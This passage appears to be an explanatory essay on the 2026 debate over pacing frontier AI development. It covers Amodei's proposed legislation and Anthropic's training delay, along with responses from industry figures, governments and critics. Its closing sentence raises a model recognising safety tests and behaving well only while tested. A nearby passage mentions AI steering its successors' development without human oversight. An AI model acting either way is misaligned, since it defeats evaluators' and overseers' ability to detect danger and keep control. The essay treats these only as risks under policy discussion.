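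The Muse delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself. But customers punish a company for faults that affect them, and Hugging Face's losses came from another company's test. Zuckerberg's argument is weakest for a catastrophe, where the company can't pay for the damage and may have no customers afterward. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

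Others distrusted the proposal because of who made it. The investor Michael Burry called it self-serving, since a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow themselves down if their unreleased models were really dangerous, without seeking special treatment from regulators. These suspicions are reasonable, but the companies' warning could still be true even if they profit from it.

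Trump refused because he didn't want the United States to lose its lead over China, and later said the country would not be "putting on brakes". China's state-run Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

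The belief that rivals won't stop is probably the most widely shared reason for speed, and people can hold it without thinking AI is safe. It is a strong objection to one country stopping alone. But winning the race is valuable only if the winner can control the result. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence first.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his proposal into principles for legislation. He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under the proposals summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't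 use a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. Developers would remain liable for harm.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of that wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Meanwhile, Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. This supports Amodei's view that voluntary restraint won't be enough, though it could equally discourage companies from trying it.

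Critics on the accelerationist side returned to Howard's concern about power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, calls much of the fear of recursive self-improvement oversimplified. It nevertheless supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, a narrow restriction that applies before anything has gone wrong.

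People who want to stop AI found the proposals far too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Representative Greg Casar again called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case in which AI needs six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September. Both figures probably overstate the delay, because a company could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. Waiting helps only if researchers can find the danger in that time, and a model that recognises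 their tests might behave well throughout.
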